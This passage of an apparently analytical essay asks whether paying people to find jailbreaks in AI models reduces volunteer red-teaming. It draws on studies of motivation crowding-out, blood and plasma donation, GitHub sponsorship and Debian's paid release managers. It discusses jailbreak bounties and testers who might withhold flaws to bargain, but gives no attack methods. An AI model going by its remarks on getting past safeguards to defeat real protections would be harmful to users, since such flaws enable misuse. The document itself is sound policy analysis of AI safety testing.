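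The second experiment was closer to volunteering. On certain days each year, Israeli pupils go from door to door in pairs to collect money for charity. Gneezy and Rustichini studied 90 pairs, who were all told why the cause mattered and that the amount each pair collected would be made public. A third of the pairs were unpaid, and they collected an average of 239 shekels. Another third were offered a reward worth 1 per cent of what they collected, and they averaged 154 shekels. The remaining third were offered 10 per cent and averaged 219 shekels.

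The small payment seems to have lowered average results mainly by leading some people not to try. Eight students offered a tenth of a shekel got no answers right, compared with four of the unpaid students. Nine of the 30 pairs offered 1 per cent collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out every student with fewer than 16 correct answers, the unpaid group averaged 33.1 and the lowest-paid group 30.7, a gap that could easily be chance. The payment may also have affected keen collectors, since the ten most successful pairs offered 1 per cent collected an average of 316 shekels, compared with 439 for the ten most successful unpaid pairs. If testers react in the same way, a small bounty would mostly stop people from starting.

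The evidence that a little pay is worse than none is fairly weak. If payment made no difference, gaps as large as those between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups would arise by chance about 9 times in 100 in the quiz and 10 in the collection, while researchers usually want fewer than 5. The evidence that raising pay from a tenth of a shekel to a full shekel improved quiz results is much stronger, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) nevertheless kept both conclusions when they published the experiments in a journal as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*.

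The researchers also tested whether people who set the pay could foresee its effect. They asked 53 other students to choose a partner's pay in the quiz and promised them a shekel for each question the partner answered correctly. Of the 53 students, 46 chose to give the partner a tenth of each shekel. Judging by the quiz results, they would have lost both the payment and some of their own earnings, because the partner would have answered fewer questions correctly than without pay. In the collection experiment, 19 out of 25 made the same kind of mistake. A developer could make it too, and would not find out unless it tracked unpaid testing as well as its own reports.

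Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that an offer of money changes how people understand the arrangement. As Dessi and Rustichini (2011) explain, students in the unpaid group could feel that the fee for turning up had already paid for their effort, while those offered a tenth of a shekel per answer could see that the experimenter was buying answers one at a time, at a poor price. Hobbyists have received no such fee from AI developers, so if this explanation is right, the quiz is a poor guide to AI testing. The charity collection is a better guide, because the pupils were working for a cause and other people would see the results.

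Frey and Jegen describe two field studies with a similar pattern, though neither is a replication. In a 1993 survey, 50.8 per cent of Swiss residents said they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. When the same people heard that parliament would pay each resident between 2,500 and 7,500 francs a year, only 24.6 per cent said they would accept it. In the other study, an Israeli daycare centre began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centre dropped the fine. They had apparently come to see lateness as something they could buy. If paying people to find flaws has a similarly lasting effect, a developer that closed a bounty would not get its old volunteers back.

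### Holding back for a better price

Some of these refusals could be bargaining. Frey and Jegen describe children who refuse to mow the lawn for nothing after their parents have paid them to do it, and treat this as crowding out. But the children may not dislike mowing any more than before. They have learned that their parents are willing to pay, and they would give up that bargaining advantage by mowing for free.

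A tester could reason in the same way. In the invented example above, an unpaid evening leaves the tester 2 better off, while an evening paid at 10 leaves the tester 6 better off even with no reputation. If refusing to work this month would persuade the developer to pay 10 from next month, the tester should refuse. Refusing only makes sense if the developer would notice. One hobbyist among thousands can't influence the price, but someone with a rare universal jailbreak might.

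Bargaining is a poor explanation for the laboratory results. The quiz students had one session at a fixed rate, so they could not raise their pay by doing badly, and Deci's students had nobody to bargain with in their free time. The Swiss residents did have a reason to bargain, but larger offers won no more support than smaller ones, which is not what one would expect if people were holding out for a reasonable price.

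In AI testing the two explanations lead to different behaviour. A tester who has lost interest stops looking for flaws, while one who is bargaining may keep looking and store up what they find. The public sees fewer jailbreaks in both cases, but a higher bounty would bring in a sudden batch of old flaws only in the second. Stored flaws are also dangerous, because the developer can't fix them and somebody else may find them.

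### Which payments for flaws are most likely to backfire

Payment can reduce people's interest only in work that already interests them. Many testers enjoy inventing an attack and watching it succeed, but far fewer would choose to spend an evening reproducing it on an older version of the model, checking whether anyone has already reported it and filling in a form. Paying for this duller work should do little harm and, judging by the evidence from Cameron and colleagues, could even increase people's interest in it. A developer worried about crowding out could therefore start by paying people to document jailbreaks that are already public.

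The effect of a payment depends on how it compares with what people think the work deserves. Gneezy and Rustichini give the example of a professor who gets an extra $200 a month to make up for a smaller office, and who might have been happier with no extra money. Anthropic's offer of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak does not look insulting, but if a hundred people each spent a week on it and one of them won the full amount, the average reward would be $150. Nobody knows whether testers react more to the prize or to the average.

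Pay that depends on the quality of the result should weaken the wish to do a task less than pay for taking part. Cameron and colleagues found no harm from it, and even Deci and colleagues found less harm than from pay for taking part. Bounties that rise with the severity of a flaw should therefore be safer than flat ones, and contracts paid by the hour carry the most risk. The developer would still get the hours it pays for under such a contract, so any loss would be in the unpaid work testers do in their free time and after the contract ends. Surprise rewards are safer still, because people can't have worked for a reward they didn't expect. A developer could send money to a hobbyist who had already published a flaw, although other hobbyists would soon expect the same.

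Paying by results can also change which flaws people look for. Frey and Jegen mention a girl who began to receive gold stars for time spent practising the violin. She lost interest in difficult new pieces and played the easy ones she already knew. Bénabou and Tirole report that people paid to solve problems tend to choose easier ones. Testers on a bounty might send in many minor variations of a known attack and leave the harder questions alone. That would support P4 even if the testers worked longer hours.

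Visibility could make payment either more or less discouraging to testers. Hobbyists tend to publish their jailbreaks under a name that others recognise, and Ariely and colleagues found that payment is most likely to backfire when others can see the work. But the 2006 model concerns a reputation for public spirit, and many testers would rather be known for skill. A bounty confirms that a flaw was real and worth money, so it may improve that kind of reputation. The developer's critics have the most to lose, because they may look less independent once they have taken its money. They could turn the payment down, but Bénabou and Tirole note that people who make a show of refusing a reward can look as if they are seeking praise, and some will accept it for that reason.

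The terms of payment affect how controlled testers feel by the developer. Frey and Jegen report a study of 116 managers at Dutch firms in which those supervised more closely by a distant parent company tended to work longer hours, while those supervised more closely by their own chief executive tended to work shorter ones. If testers are similar, they should mind the published rules of an open bounty less than a contract under which one employee of the developer assigns topics and reviews their work. An open bounty also lets them decide whether and when to work, though it rewards only the flaws the developer has chosen. A grant that let testers pick their own targets and publish what they find would involve less control than either.

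## Paying blood donors

The best-known dispute about paying volunteers concerns blood. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss published *The Gift Relationship*, which compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where blood banks paid many donors. Titmuss made two practical claims. He argued first that payment brings in worse blood, because donors who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. Laboratories could not yet test donated blood for hepatitis, so they relied on donors to tell the truth. He also argued that payment brings in less blood, because it discourages people who would have given it freely.

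### Titmuss and Arrow

*Altruism and Commerce* (Singer 1973) summarises the figures behind the second claim. Donations in England and Wales rose by 31 per cent between 1961 and 1967. Over the same period, American banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less blood, and commercial banks did not collect enough extra to prevent serious shortages. In New York, volunteers' share of the supply fell from 20 per cent in 1956 to 1 per cent in 1966. Japan apparently had no paid donors until 1951, when it began paying them to supply American forces in Korea. By the time Titmuss wrote, 98 per cent of Japanese blood came from paid donors, and the shortage was worse than in the United States.

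These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of payment, as Singer admits, because the countries differed in many other ways. The New York figure is also a share, so it would fall if commercial banks expanded, even if volunteers gave as much as before. Scholars disagree about what Titmuss claimed. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, maintain that he predicted higher costs and more waste, but not a fall in the total amount of blood. In Singer's stronger version, which is closer to the argument about AI testing, unpaid donations fall (P2) and the loss is hard to make up with purchases (P3).

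The economist Kenneth Arrow replied to Titmuss in 1972. Arrow argued that a market for blood only adds a choice, because anyone who wants to donate for nothing still can. He saw no evidence that selling blood made other people less generous, and no theory of why it should. According to *Gifts and exchanges*, AcaWiki's summary of the reply, Arrow expected payment to change who gave blood rather than how much anyone wanted to give. Titmuss's point about hepatitis was easier for an economist to accept, because payment gives donors a reason to lie about an illness.

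Singer answered that a market changes what a gift means. Patients in Britain could not buy blood at any price, so they depended on the goodwill of strangers. A young machine operator, one of the donors Titmuss surveyed, explained that sick people could not get blood from a supermarket or leave their beds to ask for it. Singer thought this donor would have been less likely to give if blood had been for sale.

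The same disagreement applies to AI testing. Arrow would have pointed out that a bounty does not stop anyone from posting a jailbreak for free. But Singer's argument implies that some people would stop volunteering once the public no longer depended on them.

Arrow and Singer also disagreed about whether generosity runs out. Arrow did not want society to "use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation". Singer thought that generosity grows with practice, and cited an experiment in which people were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed a man helping someone else. If Singer is right, volunteers who test in public encourage others to join them, and a fall in public testing would tend to lead to further falls.

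In 1975, long before anyone had settled the argument, the World Health Assembly urged countries to rely on unpaid donors. In *Last Best Gifts*, Healy credits Titmuss's book with prompting the United States to reorganise its blood system around voluntary donation. That change suggests that years of payment had not lastingly destroyed Americans' willingness to give, although new laws and policies also encouraged them. Practice elsewhere is mixed. *Blood donor incentives across 63 countries* (2023) found that half the countries surveyed used some kind of high-value incentive.

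### An offer of 50 kronor

In an experiment Upton ran in 1973, an offer of compensation made people who had never given blood more likely to donate and made previous donors less likely to. This fits the idea that payment attracts newcomers and puts off committed donors. But the economist Mario Macis points out that Upton mentioned compensation while recruiting participants, which may have affected who took part.

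Mellström and Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* reports a better-controlled test at Gothenburg University in Sweden, where blood services may not pay donors. The researchers asked students whether they would take the health examination that Swedes must complete before they can give blood. They assigned the students at random to three groups. The first was offered no money, the second was offered 50 kronor (then about $7) for taking the examination, and the third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The study measured whether students agreed to the examination, not whether they later donated. Its results cover 262 students, after the researchers excluded those who had already donated or knew that they could not.

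| Offer | All who agreed | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 38 of 89 (43%) | 28 of 54 (52%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| 50 kronor | 28 of 85 (33%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 39 of 88 (44%) | 26 of 49 (53%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |

Payment cut the share of women who agreed from 52 to 30 per cent, and the charity option brought it back to 53 per cent. The differences among men were small enough to be due to chance, as was the drop from 43 to 33 per cent among all the students.

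The result for women is fragile. If the paid women had agreed at the same rate as the unpaid ones, about 26 of the 50 would have said yes instead of 15, a difference of 11 people. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100, or 6 times in 100 after Mellström and Johannesson allowed for differences between faculties. They had no hypothesis beforehand about men and women, and dividing a sample into groups makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance. Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not find the same difference between the sexes.

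The charity option had an effect even though students who took the cash could have given it away later. The option let students show on the spot that they were not doing it for the money, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory about reputation. Of the 39 students who agreed in the group offered this option, 29 gave the money to the charity.

Mellström and Johannesson left out existing donors, so their results concern only people who might start donating. At most, the results suggest that a small bounty would discourage some newcomers from testing AI models. They provide no evidence about hobbyists who have tested models for years.

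### Rewards at real blood drives

*Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which offered rewards. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further. The share of would-be donors found ineligible did not rise, which is evidence against Titmuss's claim that paying donors brings in worse blood. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, and this displacement grew with the value of the reward.

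Suppose a blood drive that offers gift cards gets 50 donors instead of 40. If four of the extra ten would otherwise have donated in the next town, the region gains six donations, and an organiser who counts donors only at the drive with gift cards will overstate the benefit.

The same economists also ran an experiment with nearly 100,000 people, offering some of them a gift card worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011) reports that the offer again drew some donors from other drives. It also led people to bring others along, so counting only the people who got the offer would have understated its effect. The rewards still increased donations after the economists allowed for both effects.

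Macis reports that 18 of 19 rewards in field studies from Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina increased blood donations. The rewards ranged from T-shirts to a paid day off work. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although donors had named such tests among their favourite rewards in earlier surveys. Macis concludes that people's answers about hypothetical rewards poorly predict what they do. If so, asking hobbyists whether a bounty would discourage them would not settle whether paying AI testers reduces volunteering.

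Macis helped to run several of these studies and advocates rewards. Niza and colleagues, who were not involved in them, reached a more cautious conclusion. They accepted only published randomised studies, found seven, and could pool the results of five. If 10 people in 100 would donate without a reward, their estimate implies that about 12 would donate with one, but the plausible range is 9 to 15. Their conclusion that rewards have no effect and waste money is too strong, because the range includes gains that any blood service would welcome. The range also makes a large fall unlikely, so neither review supports the claim that small rewards reduce the total supply of blood.

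In one of the seven studies, offering a lottery ticket increased donation by an estimated 9 per cent among people who had rarely given blood, but made no difference among frequent donors. If persistent testers are like frequent donors, small rewards would neither encourage nor discourage them much.

There is less evidence on blood quality, which Niza and colleagues found had been measured in only two randomised studies. Gift cards made almost no difference to the share of donations that the blood service rejected (0.12 per cent with advertised rewards and 0.14 per cent without). Lottery tickets also made almost no difference, but free cholesterol tests raised the share. Those studies involved existing donors, whereas Titmuss worried mostly about new ones. Older comparisons found more infections in blood from paid donors. Macis adds that blood drives usually give the reward to everyone who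 turns up, including people who cannot donate, so nobody gains by hiding an illness.

### What happens when the reward ends

Donations fell briefly after the gift-card offer ended because people who had come early to get a card could not come back at their usual time. Donors have to wait weeks between donations. *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the journal article on the experiment, reported no long-term effects. The laboratory finding that people lose interest after a reward ends therefore did not hold for blood donors as a whole.

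The 2011 version contained one possible exception. Lacetera and colleagues reported that people who had received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who had received nothing. They suggested that the reward had weakened some donors' own motives. That explanation fits poorly with the psychological theory, in which surprise rewards are the least likely to do this. The donors may instead have been waiting for another reward. The economists left the result out of the journal version's abstract, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful about sending unexpected money to hobbyists who have already published a flaw.

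Evidence from Italy, by contrast, suggests that a reward can increase giving even after it ends. Employees there can take a paid day off work when they give blood, and *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors who lost this right still gave more often than they had before gaining it. They may have formed a habit. But people who lose the benefit because they stop working may also have more time to donate, and the benefit was not assigned at random, so the study cannot prove that the reward created lasting volunteers.

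### Paid plasma beside unpaid blood

Plasma is the liquid part of blood, and drug companies turn it into medicines for immune and bleeding disorders. In several countries, companies pay people for plasma while blood services in the same cities rely on unpaid donors to supply blood for transfusions. In the blood research, this is the closest parallel to AI testing, where developers pay for some work and hobbyists do similar work for free. Blood services have long feared the competition. The American Red Cross warned in 2019 of the "potential cannibalization" of volunteer donations.

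William English and Peter Jaworski tested whether paying plasma donors reduces unpaid blood donation in *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S.* (2020). They studied Winnipeg, Saskatoon and Moncton, where Canada's only three paid-plasma centres opened in 2016 and 2017. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got a centre with the change in places that did not, so that trends common to both cancel out. They found a small rise in unpaid blood donation, with no fall among young people, and got the same result in American cities.

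In *Blood Feud*, a 2025 talk, Jaworski reports 80 to 100 extra blood donations for every 1,000 plasma donations in Canada, and 8 to 16 in a larger set of 39 American cities. Jaworski suspects that plasma centres make people more aware of donation in general. That could explain the smaller American figure, since the United States already had many centres and a new one would raise awareness less.

Other explanations are possible. Companies may choose to open in cities where donation was going to grow anyway, and a blood service that expects competition may advertise harder. The Canadian data cover only three cities, and *Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?*, a summary of the research, notes that the effects varied from city to city. In a later review, *The blood feud* (2025), Jaworski also declares consulting fees from the plasma company CSL Behring and travel support from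 another, Grifols. The evidence against a large fall in donations is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence for a rise.

Unlike city totals, Czech data show where individual donors went. Companies began paying for plasma in Czechia in late 2006, and plasma donations rose about sevenfold between 2007 and 2010 while blood donations held steady. According to Jaworski, researchers in Brno followed donors at one public and one commercial collector. At first more people moved from the public collector to the commercial one, but by 2012 the flow had reversed. Students and other young donors had gone to the commercial centre for money and out of curiosity, but preferred the public collector once they had steady jobs. The public collector's donors get tax benefits, however, so those who went back still received some reward.

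Paid testing could similarly bring young people into the field, and some of them could later do unpaid research. But a volunteer community would notice the loss if its members left for five years before starting to return.

Surveys suggest that many paid plasma donors would never have been volunteers. *Help Is in Your Blood* cites one in which only 23 per cent of paid donors said they would give plasma without financial benefits, and another in which 56 per cent said they would stop. Macis distrusts hypothetical questions of this sort. But if the answers are roughly right, paid donors are a largely separate group from volunteers, which would explain why unpaid blood donation held up.

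Texas Medicine's *Paying Plasma Centers Proliferate as Volunteer Blood Donors Dwindle* describes the worry that people who can earn $500 or $700 a month from plasma will stop giving blood for a T-shirt. The physicians who spoke to the magazine could not say for sure whether this was happening, and called the research inconclusive. Some countries have taken precautions. According to a European Blood Alliance statement that Jaworski quotes, Canada's contract for paid plasma protects unpaid collection, and Hungarian law requires paid plasma donors to give blood as well. A developer could copy the Hungarian rule by asking paid testers to publish some of their work.

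### How far flaw-finding resembles giving blood

A patient who needs a transfusion can receive blood from any healthy donor of a compatible type, so a blood service can replace a lost volunteer with a paid donor at no loss except the cost. Flaw reports differ far more, since one tester may invent a new kind of jailbreak while another submits a small variation on an old one. The blood studies measure how much people give, so they are relevant to P2 and P3, but they cannot test P4, the premise that paid work does not replace the kind of work volunteers do.

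Arrow's point about honesty does apply to AI testing, because a bounty gives testers a reason to exaggerate. Developers can often check a report by running the attack again, which puts them in a better position than the blood banks of 1970. They could also reward testers for taking part, as blood drives do, regardless of what the testers find. That would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate. But in the laboratory experiments, rewards for just working on a task reduced later unpaid activity the most, so a developer might have to choose between encouraging honest reports and keeping testers interested in unpaid work.

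The finding most likely to apply to AI testing is that rewards draw donors away from neighbouring drives, and the effect could be larger in testing. People can give blood only a few times a year, and each donation takes little time, so no blood service depends on a few dozen donors. Testing has no such limit, and a small group may do much of the work. A developer can therefore learn little from the reassuring plasma results about the effect of hiring its most active volunteers. The sums in testing are also larger. If a $15 gift card draws more people from neighbouring drives than a $5 one, a bounty worth thousands of dollars could draw testers from a much wider range of other work.

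Hardly anyone gives blood for fun, so donors are more like testers who worry about harm, or who want others to see them as public-spirited, than like testers who enjoy beating a filter. That studies haven't found lasting damage among donors is therefore no evidence that people who test for enjoyment would still enjoy it if they were paid. Donors also produce nothing that other donors can learn from, so no study of blood donation could show what happens to a community when its most inventive members stop sharing ideas.

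Jaworski compares paid plasma donation with firefighting, which is more like AI testing because it takes training and people learn it from each other. Volunteers make up 71 per cent of firefighters in Canada and nearly 70 per cent in the United States, although many towns pay their firefighters. Paid and unpaid firefighters can therefore coexist, but the percentages don't measure how many people would volunteer if no firefighters were paid.

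A developer could easily copy the charity option from Gothenburg by letting testers who win a bounty either keep the money or name a charity to receive it. This would cost the developer about the same, and the developer's critics could accept an award without appearing to have sold their independence. The Swedish result is too fragile for a developer to count on more people taking part, but the developer would risk little by trying, because testers who want the cash could still take it.

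## Paying some members of open-source communities

Open-source developers, who write software that anyone may read, change and reuse, resemble AI testers more than blood donors do. Their work takes skill, they do it in public under names that others recognise, and they learn from what others publish. Often, some contributors to a project draw a salary while others do similar work for free.

Open-source contributors also report similar motives. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, 2024), a plan for a survey, describes a pilot in which users of GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, rated four reasons for contributing from 1 to 5. Advancing technology and benefiting society averaged 4.3, job prospects 3.4, recognition from other programmers 3.1 and extra income 2.6. These figures are rough because at most 32 of the 1,000 people invited answered the questions, and the list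 left out fun.

Few open-source programmers seem to object to money on principle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Who, What, Why and How?*, surveyed 202 GitHub users who had not signed up to receive donations. Of these, 38 per cent said they didn't contribute for money, 39 per cent said they didn't need it, and 28 per cent said their work didn't deserve it.

### Donations to programmers on GitHub

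Since May 2019, the GitHub Sponsors programme has let individuals and companies give money to programmers, either once or monthly. Programmers must sign up to be sponsored. They still choose their own work and publish it as before, so a sponsorship is more like a grant than a bounty, although some programmers promise sponsors faster help with problems. By July 2026 the programme had channelled more than $100 million (Mitchell 2026, *GitHub Sponsors tops USD $100 million for open source*).

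In an earlier paper with the same title as the survey plan, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used data on about 100,000 GitHub users to study two things: what people did once they could hope for money, and what they did after it arrived. The economists counted three activities:

- New repositories: a repository is a folder that holds a project, so a new one usually means a new project.
- Issues: an issue is a public report of a problem in a project.
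- Commits: a commit is a batch of changes to code, which they treat as a measure of effort.

To estimate the effect of hope, the economists used difference-in-differences, comparing people who joined the programme by June 2022 with people who never joined. The joiners were far more active from the start, opening an average of 5.1 issues each in late 2018, compared with 0.4 for the others. The economists therefore gave extra weight to the people in each group who most resembled the other group. To estimate the effect of money, they compared joiners who had found a sponsor with joiners who had not.

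The table converts their estimates into percentages. The ranges in brackets show how much room the data leave for chance.

| Activity | Joiners after the programme began | Joiners after their first sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| New repositories | +54% (45 to 63) | −14% (−21 to −7) |
| Issues | +72% (58 to 88) | −8% (−14 to −2) |
| Commits | +50% (14 to 96) | −4% (−26 to +24) |

Conti and colleagues themselves put the fall in new repositories at 16 per cent, but their estimate converts to 14.

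If these figures are right, the programme increased output overall. The 54 per cent rise already includes the months after people found sponsors, so the later fall did not cancel it. Only about a third of joiners found a sponsor. Money may therefore have weakened some people's wish to start projects, as P2 predicts, without reducing the total, as P3 requires.

People opened slightly fewer issues, the closest thing on GitHub to flaw reports, once they had a sponsor. Nobody was paying specifically for issues, but the drop suggests that general support for a hobbyist may not produce more reports.

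### Did the programme cause these changes?

The large initial increase is the less certain of the two results. Conti and colleagues did not know when each person had joined, so they treated every joiner as affected from May 2019. If a programmer's project became popular in 2020 and the programmer joined in 2021 to cover its costs, the extra work in 2020 would be wrongly counted as an effect of the programme. Joiners and others had followed similar trends before the launch, but that does not rule out this error.

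Zhang and colleagues did know the dates for 8,028 people who had signed up, and they found no lasting increase. Commits and comments rose slightly in the six months before people signed up and gradually fell in the six months after. The same pattern appeared around the first sponsorship. People may tend to join when they are already unusually busy, which would explain the pattern. They may also have worked harder beforehand to build a following, in which case the programme caused some of the rise. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not separate these explanations.

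They did find a tiny, brief increase in commits in the 15 days after people signed up or gained a sponsor. If one picked a programmer's total from before the first sponsorship and another's from after it, the later total would be larger only about 2.5 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. Yet half of the programmers in their survey said that sponsorship motivated them a lot or a great deal, so, as with blood donors, what programmers said about money was a poor guide to what they did.

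The evidence for a fall in new projects after a first sponsorship comes from a better comparison, because everyone compared had asked for money. NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators* (2024), a summary of research by Conti and colleagues, shows the decline still deepening ten months after the first sponsorship. The cause of the decline is less clear.

Conti and colleagues suggest that the money crowded out people's own motives, perhaps because they came to see a service to the community as a market exchange. One of two other explanations they considered is that programmers may have worked harder to attract a sponsor and then eased off, as some academics do once they have a permanent post. They think this unlikely because commits should then have fallen too. But their range for commits includes a fall of a quarter, so commits could have fallen by more than new projects did.

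The other possibility they considered is that programmers were disappointed by the sums. GitHub matched donations for a time, up to $5,000 per person in the first year, so the economists could look at what happened when the matching stopped. They found no clear change in new projects. But the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 18 per cent to a rise of 6 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the amount doesn't matter.

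A simpler explanation is that sponsors take up time. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 19 per cent of the programmers who had signed up said they did so partly to be able to give sponsors' requests priority. This would be displacement, because someone who spends Saturday fixing a sponsor's problem cannot spend it starting a new project.

### More maintenance, fewer answers

Medappa, Tunc and Li, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found evidence that sponsorship moves effort from one task to another. They also used difference-in-differences, but followed the same people on both GitHub and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. With sponsorship, people spent more effort reviewing changes that others had proposed, and proposed about as many changes of their own. On Stack Overflow, they posted fewer questions and answers but did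 about as much editing and reviewing as before.

Medappa and colleagues classify reviewing as maintenance and proposing changes as creation. They think money increases maintenance because that work is less rewarding in itself, but adds little to creation because people already want to do it. This agrees with the laboratory finding that rewards do least harm to dull tasks. But contributors who were more involved in the open-source community did less creation work once they were sponsored. In AI testing, a developer would be most likely to pay similarly involved people.

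Conti and colleagues found a fall in new repositories, whereas Medappa and colleagues measured creation by counting proposed changes, many of which improve existing projects. Both results could hold, despite seeming to contradict each other, because a programmer could start fewer projects and still propose as many changes.

The teams may also have studied different events. Another abstract by Medappa and colleagues refers to contributors "listed for sponsorship", which could include people who never received any money. Conti and colleagues found that output rose among people who hoped for money and fell among those who received it, so a study that combined the two groups might well find no change.

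All of this research concerns people who signed up for sponsorship. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2,750 of 7,465 had received any sponsorships, and only 25 had received more than 100. A programmer's number of followers predicted sponsorship far better than their number of commits. Shimada, Xiao and Hata (2022) add in *GitHub Sponsors* that people were more likely to receive donations if somebody in their community was already donating.

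If other programmers resented this and cut back, Conti and colleagues would have overstated the programme's effect. They compared joiners with people outside the programme, so a fall in the outsiders' output would look the same as a rise in the joiners'. Conti's survey plan includes a question for programmers without sponsors about how seeing someone else receive money had affected them, but it reports no answers.

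### Debian's paid release managers

The dispute over payments at Debian, the volunteer-run version of Linux, provides more direct evidence about how paying some contributors affects the unpaid ones. In September 2006, a group called Dunc-Tank began collecting donations to pay the two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, to each work full time for a month on preparing the next release. *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org* gives the release's target date as 4 December. Debian's leader, Anthony Towns, explained in an interview with Tay (2007) that Langasek had been working 18 hours a day at an ordinary job and had no time left for serious bugs.

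At least one volunteer cut back openly and immediately. Debian Weekly News (2006) announced that its author would experiment with spending less time on Debian while the project experimented with funding. A month later, 17 people signed the *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"*, reporting that volunteers had given up software packages they maintained, new packages were waiting longer for approval, and security and system administration work had shrunk. The signatories were campaigning against the payments, and they conceded that some of these things tend to happen anyway.

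Most Debian members who voted did not share their anger. Debian's *Results for General Resolution* (2006) shows that 48 people preferred to remove Towns as leader and 277 preferred not to. Members also passed a resolution stating that the project did not object to Dunc-Tank. But the opponents included people who did security work, approved packages and wrote the newsletter. A vote or survey that counted everyone equally would have underestimated how much work they could withhold.

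Some opponents worked harder instead. They set up a rival project, Dunc-Bank, to find so many serious bugs that Debian would miss its release date. Towns told Tay that this had produced a better release, and Krafft (2007) likewise said in the conference talk *Debian etch* that it had exposed hidden bugs. Paying two people had thus provoked others to test for free. Hobbyists who dislike an AI developer might react the same way if they learn that it pays testers, though a community probably couldn't rely on spite for long.

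The release missed its date and was still not out in late February 2007. eWeek's *Disgruntled Debian Developers Delay Etch* (2006) reported, based on a blog post by Barth, that developers had deliberately slowed down. Barth (2006) replied on a Debian mailing list that he had neither said nor meant this. According to eWeek's *Where the Heck Is Etch?* (2007), he later said he was quite happy with most developers' involvement.

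The delay had many other causes. Krafft attributed about 30 per cent of the release-blocking bugs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and thought the date had been unrealistic from the start. Volunteers did not finish removing some disputed software from the kernel until 5 January, a month after the deadline. The paid work seems to have gone well. Towns said that the number of blocking bugs fell from 200 to 100 while Langasek worked full time, and to between 50 and 75 during Barth's month. Krafft concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the payments from everything else. The evidence therefore shows that some volunteers withdrew because others were being paid, but not that their withdrawal delayed the release.

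The signatories objected to an employer inside the project, run by its own leaders, that chose two members over nearly 1,000 others. They did not object to companies paying employees to work on Debian, which had happened for years. An AI developer is also an outsider to the hobbyists who test its models, so its bounties should cause less resentment of this kind. The risk would be greater if a hobbyist group accepted a developer's money and shared it among a few members.

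### Volunteers beside company employees

Companies now pay for much of the work on large open-source projects, and volunteers respond to some companies better than to others. The *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* links growing company involvement to fewer new volunteers. It also cites research in which volunteer numbers rose when companies shared control of a project with other organisations. OpenStack, a large project for running data centres, had more volunteers where the participating companies had more varied aims.

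Contributions to the database MySQL rose after Sun bought it and fell after Oracle bought Sun, partly because contributors thought Sun gave something back to open source and Oracle did not. These studies compare projects that differed in many ways, so they cannot prove that a change of owner or a mixture of companies caused the difference. But they suggest that a testing programme shared by several AI developers would put off fewer volunteers than one run by a single developer for its own benefit.

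Volunteers can also leave because projects treat them worse than paid contributors. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* describes an earlier study of company-owned projects, in which volunteers waited an average of 11 days for a decision on their work, while employees waited two. The projects also rejected volunteers' work far more often. An AI developer could frustrate volunteers in the same way if its staff always read bounty submissions before unpaid reports.

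That paper mainly studies Rust, a programming language to which 4,117 people contributed between 2010 and 2021. The researchers identified 250 of them as paid by one of 55 companies. Among the core contributors, who made 80 per cent of the changes, the typical paid developer made 10.5 changes a month and the typical volunteer made 4.4. Volunteers still made up four-fifths of this core group, so company money had not driven them out of it. It is not known how many more volunteers there would have been without that money.

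Paid newcomers to Rust were also more likely to stay. Their odds of becoming productive long-term contributors were nearly five times those of volunteers who had been equally active in their first month. The researchers had expected the opposite, because companies can change their plans and reassign staff. Companies may have hired people who already intended to stay, but the result is evidence against the idea that paid contributors soon lose interest. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the salary ended.

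The division of labour in Rust was almost the reverse of what Medappa and colleagues found. Outside the core group, paid developers spent more of their effort on new features, and volunteers spent more on improving existing code. This is probably because employers assign tasks. A company can pay for a feature it needs, whereas a sponsor usually gives money out of gratitude for an existing project and wants someone to keep it running. The payer's aims therefore have a large influence on which work gets done, and payment does not favour maintenance in general.

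### Creation and maintenance in flaw-finding

Testing AI models also involves both creation and maintenance. Thinking of a new way to get past a model's safeguards is creation. Maintenance includes running last year's jailbreaks against this year's model and checking whether a stranger's report is genuine. The table matches the sponsorship results with the most similar testing tasks.

| Open-source task | Change with sponsorship | Nearest task in flaw-finding |
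|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | Down 14% (Conti and colleagues) | Inventing a new kind of attack |
| Proposing a change to a project | No clear change overall, but down among the most involved (Medappa and colleagues) | Adapting a known attack to another model |
| Reporting a problem | Down 8% (Conti and colleagues) | Reporting a flaw found by chance |
| Reviewing other people's changes | Up (Medappa and colleagues) | Reproducing and grading other people's reports |
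| Answering questions on another website | Down (Medappa and colleagues) | Teaching newcomers on Discord |

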